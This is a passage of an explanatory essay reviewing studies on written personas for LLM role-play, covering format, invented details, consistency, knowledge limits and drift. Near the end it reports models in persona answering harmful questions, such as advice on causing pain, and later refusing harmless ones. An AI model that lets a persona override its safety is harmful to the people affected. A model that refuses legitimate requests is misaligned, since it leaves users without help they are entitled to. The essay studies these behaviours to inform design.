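The best test of format keeps the content the same. In *Fame Fades, Nature Remains*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) wrote profiles of 211 characters in labelled fields, ranging from age and appearance to goals, morality and ways of expressing emotion. A language model then rewrote each profile as 500 to 600 words of continuous prose, with instructions to leave nothing out. Five models played the characters from both versions.

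The researchers used two existing tests, with GPT-4o as the judge in both. In PersonaGym, the model answers single questions in character, and the judge scores the answers from 1 to 5 on five criteria. In CoSER, three characters talk to each other for up to 18 turns, and the judge deducts points for flaws in how human the characters seem, how faithful they are to their profiles and how good the story is.

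Jun and colleagues report that scores with fields and with prose differed by at most 0.03 points on single questions. Their detailed results, however, show OLMo-3.1-32B scoring about 0.07 points higher with fields. That is still tiny on a five-point scale, and nearly all of it came from the rating for toxic language.

The study also compared known characters, such as those from *Harry Potter* and *Breaking Bad*, with characters that a language model invented, and moral characters with immoral ones. The table gives the differences on the multi-turn test, where average scores ranged from about 19 to 43 out of 100.

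| Model | Fields minus prose | Known minus invented | Moral minus immoral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.3 | −2.8 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.5 | −1.7 | 8.4 |
| Mistral-Small | −1.5 | −3.3 | 5.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.8 | −2.0 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.9 | −2.5 | 5.2 |

Compared with prose, labelled fields helped two models and hurt three, and the average difference was close to zero. But on faithfulness to the profile, the criterion closest to what a designer wants, the two largest models scored higher with fields (29.5 against 24.4 in DeepSeek and 18.8 against 15.9 in Qwen3-235B). In DeepSeek, a lower score for seeming human cancelled most of that gain. The three smaller models were slightly more faithful with prose. Stronger models may benefit from labelled fields, but human raters checked only the other two comparisons.

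Comparing known and invented characters helps show whether written facts can replace what is in the weights. A model's training data includes a great deal about Harry Potter but nothing about a character invented for the experiment. With a full profile in the prompt, known and invented characters scored about the same on single questions, and the invented ones did slightly better in longer conversations in every model. Swapping a known character's name, age, gender, origin and appearance with those of the most similar invented character changed the multi-turn scores by about one point at most. A detailed profile therefore seems to be enough for a model to play a character that was not in its training data. The study doesn't show how well the models would have played the known characters without a profile.

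Immoral characters affected scores more than format did. Jun and colleagues report losses of 5.9 to 9.2 points for these characters on the multi-turn test. The largest loss is DeepSeek's, but its scores on the separate criteria average to a loss of 5.2, the figure in the table above. Even 5.2 points is about twice the largest effect of format.

Immoral characters also scored 0.2 to 0.4 points lower than moral ones on the single-question test, but this gap is mostly an artefact of the scoring. It comes almost entirely from the rating for toxic language, which penalises such language even when it suits the character. Qwen3-8B's moral characters scored 4.87 on this rating and its immoral ones 2.99, while the two groups were nearly equal on the other four criteria.

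The multi-turn loss is harder to dismiss because immoral characters were also 5 to 11 points less faithful to their profiles. To check whether immorality itself was responsible, the researchers had a model rewrite the profiles, reversing the morality of everything except the basic personal details. Making moral characters immoral cut Qwen3-235B's score from 38.1 to 15.9, and making immoral characters moral raised it from 29.7 to 33.1. Both changes are in the expected direction, but characters who were immoral from the start scored 29.7, so a good part of the fall to 15.9 must have another cause. The rewritten profiles may have been less coherent or, for famous heroes, may have conflicted with what the model already knew.

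Whether the bookstore clerk's persona is written as fields or prose probably matters less than whether the clerk is kind or cruel.

### Why a designer might still want structure

These results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Jun and colleagues rearranged a profile but kept nearly all of its content, and a modern language model can read either arrangement. Pal and Traum compared formats that delivered different facts and led to replies of different lengths. In ThinkPersona, the graph improved the model's training examples.

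The studies also measured different things. A judge who scores a whole conversation for human-likeness and story may not notice or mind an invented detail, such as a sister the character never had. A program that checks each reply against the character's known lines is much more likely to flag it. A format could therefore reduce invented details without improving the role-play. This is roughly what happened in Pal and Traum's test, where the graph had the best factual support but the weakest match with the character's voice.

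Neither kind of score measures the work a designer does before and after the conversation. If the clerk's profile has a field for the workplace, the designer can change the bookstore to a bakery by replacing one entry. In a 600-word description, the designer would have to find every sentence that depends on the bookstore, or have a model rewrite the text and then check that nothing else had changed. Jun and colleagues relied on labelled fields in their experiments to exchange the personal details of two characters, or to reverse a character's morals while keeping the name and appearance. They could also see from the fields that, as they added immoral characters to a scene, scores for goals and morality fell the most, while those for personality traits such as extraversion held fairly steady.

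Separate records also make retrieval possible. Pal and Traum's system could send the model 110 tokens instead of about 2,000 because it stored the writers' answers as individual items. Automatic checks also need small units of information. To check their profiles' accuracy, Jun and colleagues had a model split each one into single facts, about 153 on average, and compared these with the source material, which supported 92% of them. A designer who keeps the persona as short, separate statements has already done this splitting and can run the same kind of check on the model's replies.

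These are good reasons to store a persona in a structured form, and the designer can still convert it to prose before the model sees it. But they are reasons of convenience, and none of these studies tested whether editing a field changes the model's behaviour more precisely than making the same edit in a paragraph. Researchers could test this by making the same bakery edit in both formats and applying the two-answer measure that Zhou and colleagues used for single attributes in their experiments. In those experiments, editing a single line in a long profile had only about a tenth of its usual effect, so editing a field might also have little effect, even though it takes only seconds.

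## Invented and contradictory details

A profile in any format specifies only some details about a persona. If a user asks the bookstore clerk about siblings and the profile doesn't mention them, the model still has to reply, so it samples an answer that would be plausible for such a person.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares this process to a game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object at the start and answers questions about it. A language model answers without picking an object, so each answer only has to fit the previous ones. When the guesser gives up, the model names an object that fits them all, and if it generates that reply again, it may name a different object that also fits. The paper argues that a model similarly keeps several possible characters open at once rather than fully committing to one. According to *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which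 describes a classroom version of the game, the object stays undetermined unless an external constraint fixes it. A written fact can provide that constraint for a persona.

Suppose the weights give the clerk no siblings with probability 0.5, one with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.2. As with the clerk's unspecified shift, two separate conversations then agree with probability 0.38. If five details are independent and equally uncertain, two conversations agree on all five with probability 0.38⁵, or about 0.008. If the details are instead written into the persona and the model follows each one 98% of the time, two conversations agree on any one of them with probability at least 0.98², or about 0.96, and on all five about 82% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide because real details are seldom independent. A clerk who mentions a husband, for example, is more likely to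 mention children.

Within one conversation, a model can repeat its first answer because that answer stays in the text it reads, but several answers can still imply a contradiction together. In *PICon*, Kim and colleagues questioned a persona that gave its spouse's full name, later said that a person of that name had died in 2004, and then dated the marriage to 2018. These statements conflict only when all three are combined. Each new detail has to fit all the earlier ones, and ten details already form 45 pairs.

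### Why models fill the gaps

Models usually fill gaps in a description rather than leave them open, and a study of user profiles helps explain why. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about a person and six tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. A separate model then judged whether the three facts supported each claim about the person. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims went beyond the evidence. About a quarter of these relied on stereotypes, such as a minimalist apartment for a software engineer, and the rest had no basis.

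The share of unsupported claims depended more on the task than on the model. For apartments, 58% of claims were unsupported, compared with 27% for gifts, which the models could choose from the person's stated interests. Letters of recommendation had the most pure invention, since such letters usually describe achievements and the three facts contained hardly any. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer from the facts, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect.

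The overall rate partly reflects the choice of tasks, because nobody can describe an unseen apartment without making things up. But a question about the clerk's siblings also calls for a definite answer that the profile doesn't contain. An invented claim about a real user may be false. The clerk has no real family, so inventing a sister causes trouble only if the detail contradicts something else or the designer doesn't want it.

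### The source of the hallucination charge

*You Truly Understand What I Need*, which Kane and Schubert cited for the claim about hallucination, uses conversations about landmarks in which the persona describes the user. In one, the user asked about a Disneyland submarine ride based on *Finding Nemo*, which the profile listed as the user's favourite cartoon. A version of BART, a small language model, replied that the user was a fan of "the 'Fantasy' film".

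The researchers compared two sizes of BART and two of GPT-2 with their own system, which selects relevant profile sentences and encyclopedia passages before it replies. For each of 50 conversations, three crowd workers ranked the five systems' replies from 1 (most hallucinated) to 5 (least hallucinated). The new system had an average rank of 4.35, and the others ranged from 2.45 to 3.02.

This is reasonable evidence that selecting the right facts helped small models of that period. But the ranks show only which system did better, not how often any of them invented details, and the paper acknowledges that 50 conversations is a small sample. We can also learn little about the clerk from this study, because it did not test a persona drawn from the model's own weights, and BART and GPT-2 are far weaker than any model a designer would use today.

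### Fifty turns of interrogation

Kim and colleagues provide more relevant evidence, using a method based on a declassified CIA report about the Hungarian secret police. The interrogators asked connected follow-up questions, confronted suspects with outside facts and made them tell the same story repeatedly.

In the automated version, GPT-5 first asks ten questions on topics such as age, work and family, then 40 follow-ups, each based on the persona's earlier answers. Another model picks out claims that a web search can check, such as whether a university offers a certain course, and the persona has to confirm that the search found what it meant. Finally, GPT-5 repeats the ten opening questions.

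The method produces three scores between 0 and 1. Internal consistency is

IC = 2an / (a + n),

where a is the share of questions that received a substantive answer and n is the share of replies that contradicted nothing the persona had said before. This average is low whenever either part is low, so a persona can't score well by dodging questions. One that answers a fifth of them and never contradicts itself gets only 0.33. External consistency has the same form:

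EC = 2cp / (c + p),

where c is the share of turns with a checkable claim and p is the share of confirmed claims that the search did not refute. Retest consistency is the share of the ten opening questions that received matching answers both times.

Kim and colleagues questioned ten personas from each of eight groups, along with 63 people who answered as themselves. Five groups relied on prompts or retrieval: Nemotron, Human Simulacra, DeepPersona, Twin 2K 500 and the descriptive personas from *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*. OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM were fine-tuned models, and the eighth group came from Character.ai.

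| Group | Substantive answers (a) | No contradiction (n) | Internal | External | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Descriptive personas | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| DeepPersona | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.89 |
| Twin 2K 500 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
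| Character.ai | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

No group matched people on all three scores taken together. The three best groups relied on prompts or retrieval, and the two fine-tuned groups came last.

The separate columns show that Consistent LLM scored badly because four-fifths of its replies did not properly answer the question. It contradicted itself in only 4% of its replies, slightly less often than people did. Its failure to answer probably also explains much of its low retest score, since the evaluator counted even a person's "I already answered that" as a mismatch. Some personas did change their answers, however. In the groups with low retest scores, one persona changed its birth year from 1999 to 1944, although its first answer was still in view.

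Character.ai, by contrast, answered readily but contradicted itself in a quarter of its replies, and the search refuted about a fifth of its confirmed claims. It still had the highest external score, above that of people, because it made so many checkable claims. Its personas were also public figures, whose lives are easier to look up. A high external score therefore doesn't mean that a persona invents little. Across the groups, the searches exposed inventions such as a nonexistent website for a tour company and a master's programme that a real business school did not offer.

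The experiment can't settle whether written personas are more consistent than personas from the weights. The prompted and fine-tuned groups ran on different base models, which may explain the gap. Kim and colleagues also looked for personas with concrete attributes such as an age and an occupation, so the fine-tuned models were playing characters that someone had described. A fairer test would give the same persona to two copies of one base model, one through a prompt and the other through fine-tuning.

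### What a few written attributes settle

Models can get a persona's details wrong even when the prompt states them. In *Know Thyself*, Bhat, Shukla and Karande (2025) gave models profiles and asked questions that depended on the persona's name, age or gender. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o answered 75% of the questions correctly, Llama 3 70B 68%, Gemma 2 9B 50% and Mixtral 39%.

Many of the questions behind these low scores were puzzles built on basic facts. One asked for the persona's last name spelled backwards, and another asked how many birthdays the persona would have celebrated at one every five years. A model that can't reverse "Nakamura" may still have the right name. When Bhat and colleagues supplied a list of possible answers, Mixtral's accuracy rose to 75% and GPT-4o's to 79%. Part of the rise may come from guessing, but it also suggests that the models often had the fact and failed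 to work out the answer. Current models are much better at such puzzles, so the figures are probably out of date.

A written attribute might also help indirectly, by making unwritten ones more stable. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, tested this with five open models. They assigned each model a mood, an occupation, a personality or a political stance, and then checked all four characteristics in surveys, essays, social media posts and chats. They measured consistency by entropy,

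H = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log |X|,

where P(x) is the share of replies that express option x and |X| is the number of options. H is 0 if every reply expresses the same option and 1 if the replies are spread evenly. The clerk's siblings would score 0.94. A written fact that the model follows 98% of the time would score about 0.09 if the other replies all gave the same wrong answer.

When the prompt gave Llama 3.3 70B only an occupation, the model's entropy was 0.23 for occupation, 0.05 for mood, 0.16 for personality and 0.74 for politics. It was therefore more consistent in mood and personality, which the prompt didn't specify, than in its assigned occupation. Reusens and colleagues attribute this to defaults and stereotypes. Unless told otherwise, the models tended to be cheerful, agreeable and conscientious. In Qwen 2.5 32B, every occupation except the economist came across as extroverted.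 In chats, the researchers found no significant difference in consistency between assigned and unassigned characteristics.

So the clerk's job may well come with a stable temperament that the designer didn't choose. The politics figure is less worrying than it looks, because the researchers treated neutral replies as random. A reply about music that reveals no political view therefore counts as inconsistent even though it contradicts nothing. They also studied only broad characteristics. A model can infer very little about how many siblings someone has from the fact that they work in a bookstore.

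### More facts, or a smaller role

The obvious remedy is to write a more detailed profile. Kim and colleagues tested one persona from each group with whole interviews on a single topic, such as the persona's job or education. Average internal consistency fell from 0.69 in the ordinary interview to between 0.59 and 0.64. Some personas stopped giving substantive answers, while others kept inventing details that weren't in their profiles and contradicted them when later questions returned to the subject. Personas with broad, structured profiles were generally more consistent. The one from Nemotron scored between 0.88 and 0.96, compared with 0.96 in the ordinary interview. With only one persona per group, this is weak evidence that breadth helps, and it doesn't show how much.

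The facts also have to cover what people ask about. Twin 2K 500 draws on real people's answers to more than 500 questions, yet its personas gave substantive answers to only 38% of the interrogator's questions. Survey answers may reveal a lot about someone's opinions but leave out their employer's name or the year they married.

No profile can cover everything, so a designer can also try to narrow the range of questions the persona faces. In *Deep Persona* (unrelated to the DeepPersona group above), Dror, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026) recommend giving a model a reactive role in a fixed scene, such as a patient in a therapy session. A patient mostly has to respond, while a therapist has to lead the conversation and deal with almost anything a client brings up. An expert can also specify the patient's history, motives and boundaries in advance.

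Dror and colleagues expect such limits to reduce hallucination and breaks in character. This is plausible, since a clerk who only helps customers find books will get fewer questions about family than one who chats with them all evening. However, their main score measures how closely a dialogue resembles human conversation, so it doesn't show how much the limits reduce invented details. The limits also can't be used in companion apps and other products where users are supposed to ask about anything.

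### Stating what the persona doesn't know

Designers often want a persona not to know certain things. A reply that uses that knowledge contradicts the specification, just as a reply that gives the persona more sisters than specified does. Models frequently violate such limits even when they can state them correctly.

In *CHARM*, Han, Park and colleagues (2026) had models play 40 real and fictional characters and answer yes-or-no questions about whether the character knew of something outside their time or world. In a separate run, the models answered multiple-choice questions about the same things, with an option to decline. GPT-5.5 correctly denied the knowledge 87% of the time but declined the factual question only 45% of the time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the rates were 94% and 64%. Across all the questions, GPT-5.5 recognized the limit in one run but broke it in the other in 50% of cases,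 and Gemini in 34%. These results show that recognizing a limit isn't enough to make a model respect it, although the exam-like format may encourage answering, so models could break limits less often in open conversation.

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, found the same gap in open conversation. In one scene, a character who doesn't understand Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. The prompt includes the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character knows. A companion then asks what the mechanics said. To allow for lucky guesses, every scene has a twin with a different hidden object and place, and the score is

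D = (share of replies that use the scene's own fact) − (share that use the twin's fact).

Averaged over 11 open models, D was 67 percentage points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72 for speech the character couldn't hear. In the foreign-language scenes where a model had correctly stated what the character could perceive, D was still 68.

Proprietary models did much better. Five of the six scored 9 points or less and still used information that the character was allowed to have. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 26 when the prompt listed only the character's languages, but 3 when it reasoned more before replying. Stating explicitly in the prompt that the character doesn't speak the language reduced the open models' average by 33 points, though six of the 11 still scored between 39 and 69.

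Prompt format also had a large effect, whereas Jun and colleagues found that fields and prose gave nearly the same role-play scores. Changing only the layout of the scene data raised Gemma 4 31B from 0 to 62 points for unheard speech. Changing four features of the prompt together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 and Sonnet from 0.5 to 13. Designers therefore can't assume that a limit tested in one template will hold in another.

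Zhang stopped the leak by leaving out the forbidden text and giving the models only what the character could observe. The character could still report what it had perceived. This works if the secret would otherwise be in the prompt, for instance in a game that stores what every character has seen. It can't help with the characters in *CHARM*, whose forbidden knowledge is in the weights, or remove the clerk's invented sister, who also comes from the weights.

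### Declining to answer

A model can also be trained to refuse questions it can't answer. In *MusicTwins*, Liessens Dujardin and Miao (2026) trained a model to answer questions about music as particular Reddit users would. Some training questions asked for a personal fact missing from the user's writings, or assumed something false. The correct response to these was a short refusal in the user's voice.

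On a small validation set, the model handled 36% of such questions correctly before training and 86% after the first stage. But its score on questions that required going beyond the evidence, such as which of two recordings the person would prefer, fell from 42 to 29 out of 100. The later stages raised the two scores to 93% and 50. In the final test with ten new personas, correct refusals rose only from 40% to 58%. The confidence interval for the change ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 40, so the training may have helped a lot or not at all.

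The early drop shows why a test needs both questions the persona should answer and questions it should decline. *Staying In Character* (2026) includes 2,442 questions that characters from eight novels could answer at a given point in the story and 1,944 that they could not. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the two sets, so a character that refuses every question scores zero.

Whether a model should decline to answer depends on the persona. A model that imitates a real person should admit when it lacks a fact, because a guess could be wrong. A fictional clerk can't plausibly say "I don't know whether I have any sisters". The clerk could avoid the question in character, perhaps by saying that family is private, but a friendly clerk who deflects every personal question soon seems odd. In *PICon*, such a clerk would get a low score for internal consistency despite contradicting nothing.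 Declining probably works best when the designer has chosen the topics in advance and given the persona a reason to avoid them.

### Storing the invented answer

Designers who don't mind what the clerk's family is like can let the model invent it once and save the answer as a persona fact. The model can then follow that fact in later conversations, like any other written one. This resembles generating schemas or memories before deployment, except that users' questions determine which details the system creates. The system needs a rule for two users who ask at the same moment, since it might otherwise save both answers.

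A store of invented facts needs checking. In a small trial, Sun and colleagues had models maintain a profile of a user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from three stated facts to an average of 125 inferred attributes. The five models whose profiles grew fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of their inferences from one round to the next, and no model withdrew one because a later message contradicted it. One profile still described an "urban professional lifestyle" after the user mentioned visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The trial covered only two users, and some of the growth is unsurprising because the prompt told the models to preserve earlier attributes. Still, the results suggest that a model won't reliably correct its own record.

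Sun and colleagues recommend labelling each entry as stated, inferred from evidence or generated without evidence. For the clerk, useful labels would be "written by the designer" and "invented in conversation". The system could then give the designer's facts priority when entries conflict, and the designer could review the inventions and delete unwanted ones. For automatic checking, a separate model would be safer than the one that wrote the entries. In the main experiment, models that reported fewer of their own unsupported claims tended to make more such claims, though with only 12 models this correlation is uncertain.

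Users can also add facts to the store. If someone asks "How are your two brothers?" and the clerk plays along, the system may save the brothers as a fact about the clerk, and every later customer will hear about them. *MusicTwins* includes false-premise questions of this kind. Rejecting them matters more for a clerk whose answers are saved than for one that forgets each conversation. Even if the clerk is trained to reject them, the system should save only details that the clerk mentioned first.

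## Overuse, resistance and loss of a written persona

Checking what goes into the clerk's record doesn't determine how the model will use it. The model may mention the clerk's two sisters to a customer who only wants a cookbook, or it may start responding as an ordinary assistant after an hour of conversation.

### Facts that nobody asked for

The study by Shin and colleagues, whose consistency scores rose with every fact they supplied, also measures overuse directly. GPT-4o labelled the topics of the user's last message and of the persona facts in the reply. The score has the form

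overuse = m / (1 + m),

where m compares the number of facts in the reply with the number the message called for, averaged over topics, with extra weight for any excess. A reply without persona facts scores 0, and a reply with one fact on the topic the user raised scores about 0.5. A single fact on a topic the user didn't raise brings the score close to 1. The scores are therefore not percentages of bad replies.

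The table shows the same four models' scores on PersonaChat and on MBTI-S2Conv, a dataset with longer, more descriptive personas. It separates scores for messages on topics the persona covers from scores for messages on other topics.

| Facts in the prompt | PersonaChat, other topics | PersonaChat, covered topics | MBTI-S2Conv, other topics | MBTI-S2Conv, covered topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
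| Matching facts only | – | 0.75 | – | 0.87 |
| One unrelated fact added | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Whole persona | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

The scores in the top row are high because models mention personal details even without a persona, for instance by picking them up from earlier turns. The increases are more informative. On PersonaChat, one irrelevant fact raised the score about three-quarters as much as the whole persona did. In one example, a user asked about knitting, the persona's favourite hobby, and Llama 3.1 mentioned a tattoo in its answer.

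Shin and colleagues suspect that training teaches models to satisfy every condition in a prompt, so the models treat a persona fact as an instruction to carry out. If so, this tendency should be visible in the activations before the model writes anything. They found a direction for the tendency in the activations, much as others had for evil and sycophancy, but by comparing prompts instead of replies. Some prompts contained the whole persona and others only the matching facts.

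While the model replied, they subtracted a multiple of this direction from the activations in one layer. Across three open models, this lowered overuse from 0.86 to 0.65 on PersonaChat and from 0.81 to 0.71 on MBTI-S2Conv. For Llama, the subtraction lowered overuse from 0.92 to 0.74, while asking the model to reason step by step first lowered it only to 0.87. Human raters compared 50 pairs of replies from each dataset and found the steered reply more appropriate in 76% of the PersonaChat pairs and 68% of the MBTI-S2Conv pairs.

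These results are encouraging, but people barely agree on how much persona is appropriate. When three workers rated the same replies in another test, their agreement was only 0.155 out of 1. Bringing up a new subject also doesn't necessarily make someone a bad conversationalist.

A designer without access to the activations can leave unrelated facts out of the prompt. For messages on covered topics in PersonaChat, that lowered overuse from 0.86 to 0.75. However, a topic filter can drop a relevant fact, such as the clerk's old back injury when a customer asks the clerk to carry some boxes. *PGMem* (2026) reports this problem in systems that remember facts about users. Retrieval by similarity missed facts that a request depended on but didn't resemble, and following stored links between facts and events recovered them.

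### When the user contradicts the text

A written fact can also lose to something the user says. Koo, Kim and Lim (2026), in *I Know, but I Don’t Know!*, put facts about the user in the system prompt, such as "I like to play with my dolls", and then had the user state the opposite. They sorted the replies into those that held to the prompt, those that went along with the user, and those that wavered. With a and s as the shares of the first two kinds, their score is

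APC = ½ (1 + a − s).

At most 2.2% of replies wavered, so the score is nearly the same as the share of replies that held to the prompt. For a single message, the four models, all now old, scored 0.18 (ChatGPT), 0.34 (Mistral), 0.49 (Llama 3.1) and 0.52 (Claude 3.5).

The latest message had more influence than earlier ones. Models held to the prompt more often when only the conversation history contradicted it, and least often when the history and the latest message both did. Every model also held to the prompt more often when the researchers turned the user's statement into a question.

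Going along with the user is often right here, since users know whether they like dolls and the prompt may be wrong. But a customer who says "But you told me you love fashion" has no authority over the clerk's own tastes. The study doesn't test this case, though a model that drops a written fact about the user after one sentence might also drop one about itself. A designer could state in the prompt which facts the user may correct and which are fixed. Tests of that rule should include flat statements as well as questions, because questions seem to be the easier case.

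### Negative facts

A model may have more trouble with a persona sentence like "I do not care about fashion" than with one like "I work in a bookstore". In *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation*, Jun and Lee (2025) used a classifier to label persona sentences as positive, negative or neutral, and combined them into profiles. Four models of 7 to 9 billion weights then wrote a total of about 58,000 whole conversations between pairs of characters with these profiles. A separate model checked the utterances against the profiles.

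| Model | Contradictions, two negative profiles | Two positive profiles | One of each | Original profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.7% | 9.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.5% | 8.8% | 12.6% | 15.3% |
| Ministral 8B | 9.9% | 5.8% | 10.5% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.6% | 7.6% | 13.4% | 16.1% |

Jun and Lee conclude that models overemphasize negative personas, which produces more statements that match the profile and more that contradict it. In one conversation, a character says they eat junk food, and the other character, whose profile has no such fact, joins in about being short and overweight until the two profiles become hard to tell apart. Models used positive facts more selectively, leaving some out when they didn't suit the conversation.

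The last column complicates this explanation, because the original profiles, which were not sorted by sentiment, led to more contradictions than the negative ones in three of the four models. The results show more clearly that cheerful profiles are unusually easy to follow. That would make sense if the default persona is already cheerful and agreeable, since the weights and the written profile would then favor the same behavior. Such a default would also fit the weaker portrayal of immoral characters. Three human raters gave positive pairs higher scores than negative ones for consistency (2.51 against 2.40 out of 3) and coherence (2.30 against 2.12), but they read only 40 conversations of each kind.

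A cheerful character also lost most of its advantage when its partner was negative, so the same profile can work well with one customer and badly with another. As a remedy, Jun and Lee suggest generating one turn at a time, listing neutral facts before positive ones, and adding a short instruction to take care with negative and neutral facts. They report that this made conversations more consistent and coherent.

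### Many profiles, similar characters

A game with fifty shopkeepers needs fifty different personas. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,144 profiles, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, hobbies and appearance. They had eight models answer a 44-question personality test as each character, then compared the answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

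One of their measures, coverage, is the share of real people who have at least one simulated character close to them in the space of possible answers. "Close" means no further away than that person's nearest few human neighbours. Another estimates the number of independent ways in which similar characters differ. A third counts how many of the five answer options the characters effectively use:

E = 1 / Σ p_c²,

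where p_c is the share of characters who choose option c. E is 1 if everyone gives the same answer and 5 if the answers are spread evenly. The last column of the table shows how far apart characters with a high and a low level of a trait scored on that trait, in standard deviations.

| Population | Coverage | Independent dimensions | Options used | Gap between high and low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
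| People | 1.00 | 14.4 | 3.69 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 2.98 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 3.23 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 3.36 | 7.8 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 6.8 | 3.58 | 11.0 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 1.36 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 4.49 | 1.1 |

No model came close to people on all the measures. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, gave the neutral answer "3" 84% of the time. MiniMax-M2-Her produced plenty of variety, but hardly any of it resembled human answers, and it followed the assigned traits poorly. Xiao and colleagues raised the number of character profiles from 50 to 1,100, but this barely helped, and the simulated populations stayed far below the human one.

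The models that followed their profiles best also exaggerated the most. Every model whose trait scores correlated above 0.9 with the assigned levels had a gap of more than 6 standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues' comparison with typical differences of 0.1 to 0.5 between groups of people is too harsh, because if human scores follow a normal curve and people are sorted into thirds by their own scores, the top and bottom thirds differ by about 4 standard deviations. The best-following models still exceed this, and Qwen3-32B's gap is three times as large.

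Some of the clustering also comes from the profiles, which describe each trait as low, neutral or high. But Qwen3-32B's answers formed separate clusters even when it used profiles of the 2,058 people in the human sample, so the coarse labels can't fully explain the clustering.

The models used the written attributes unevenly when they introduced themselves in character. On average, they mentioned gender in 89% of introductions, country in 86%, politics in 57%, age in 30% and social class in 23%. It is normal not to mention one's class. An attribute can also affect behaviour without appearing in the text, but on 131 moral questions, a character's assigned politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. In Qwen3-4B, all 1,144 characters gave the same answer to 17 of these questions.

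Further training for role-play lowered coverage from 0.47 to 0.16 in Llama and from 0.64 to 0.56 in Qwen3-32B. A related Qwen model with an additional stage of reinforcement learning reached only 0.38. Xiao and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models, which may do better. Until someone tests them, the designer of the fifty shopkeepers should ask all of them the same questions and check that the answers differ. For a single clerk, the risk is that an attribute such as "working class" has no effect. Describing how the attribute affects what the clerk does might work better than the label.

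### A hundred rounds later

All these problems can appear in the first reply, but a persona can also start well and fade. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues measured this fading in *Persistent Personas?* (2025). They tested seven models, from the 4-billion-weight Gemma 3 to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, the computer HAL 9000 and Michael Scott from *The Office*.

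Testing a persona after a hundred rounds is expensive if every test question needs its own long conversation. The researchers therefore generated each conversation once and reused it. They sent a model 102 user messages in a fixed order and saved its replies. Then they cut the conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from 0 rounds to all 102, which gave ten histories or prefixes. To test the persona after k rounds, they put the prefix h_k before a test question x and scored the reply:

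M(k) = average over x of s( f(p, h_k, x) ).

Here p is the persona in the system prompt, f is the model and s is the scoring rule. Each test question starts from the saved prefix, so the questions can't influence one another. The prefix includes the model's own earlier replies, so any fading of the persona up to that point carries over. However, the user's messages were written in advance and didn't respond to what the character said.

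Each conversation was either an interview or a task. In the interviews, the user asked about the character's childhood, fears and favourite books. In the task conversations, the user sent requests from a collection of real chats, such as one for a shortbread recipe or one for a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. As a baseline, a model without a persona received the same messages.

The characters' knowledge, style and consistency all got worse over the conversation, and more so in the task conversations. Their personality scores moved away from the intended values and towards the baseline. The researchers also looked for word combinations that distinguished each character from the baseline, such as "Gaston" with "fights", and found 41% fewer after the full conversation. Larger models lost less, though even the largest lost a significant amount.

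Fading had some benefits, because the personas had made the models worse at other things. At the start, models with a persona answered general requests less well than the baseline. In the interviews, this difference shrank as the character faded. In the task conversations, quality rose at first and then fell, both with and without a persona. A language model judged the general answers, and it agreed with a human only slightly better than chance. But personas also lowered accuracy on a program-scored test of following instructions, such as using four different conjunctions in a reply, so the drop in quality is probably real.

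Safety changed in a similar way. The researchers used 450 questions, some harmful and some that only sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python script. At first, models with a persona answered more of the harmful questions than the baseline did, but their refusals rose towards the baseline in both kinds of conversation. Gemma playing Lestat, for instance, gave advice on causing pain before any conversation but refused after 102 rounds. In the interviews, this change was partly overcaution, because the models also began to refuse more harmless questions. After 102 rounds of interview, Gemma playing the witch Mary Sibley refused to help stage a massacre for a television show, although it had helped at the start.

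A designer can't count on this improvement, because it comes from losing the persona. These conversations were also longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chats, so most users see only the early rounds, when the persona is strongest and the model answers more harmful questions.

### Why the persona fades

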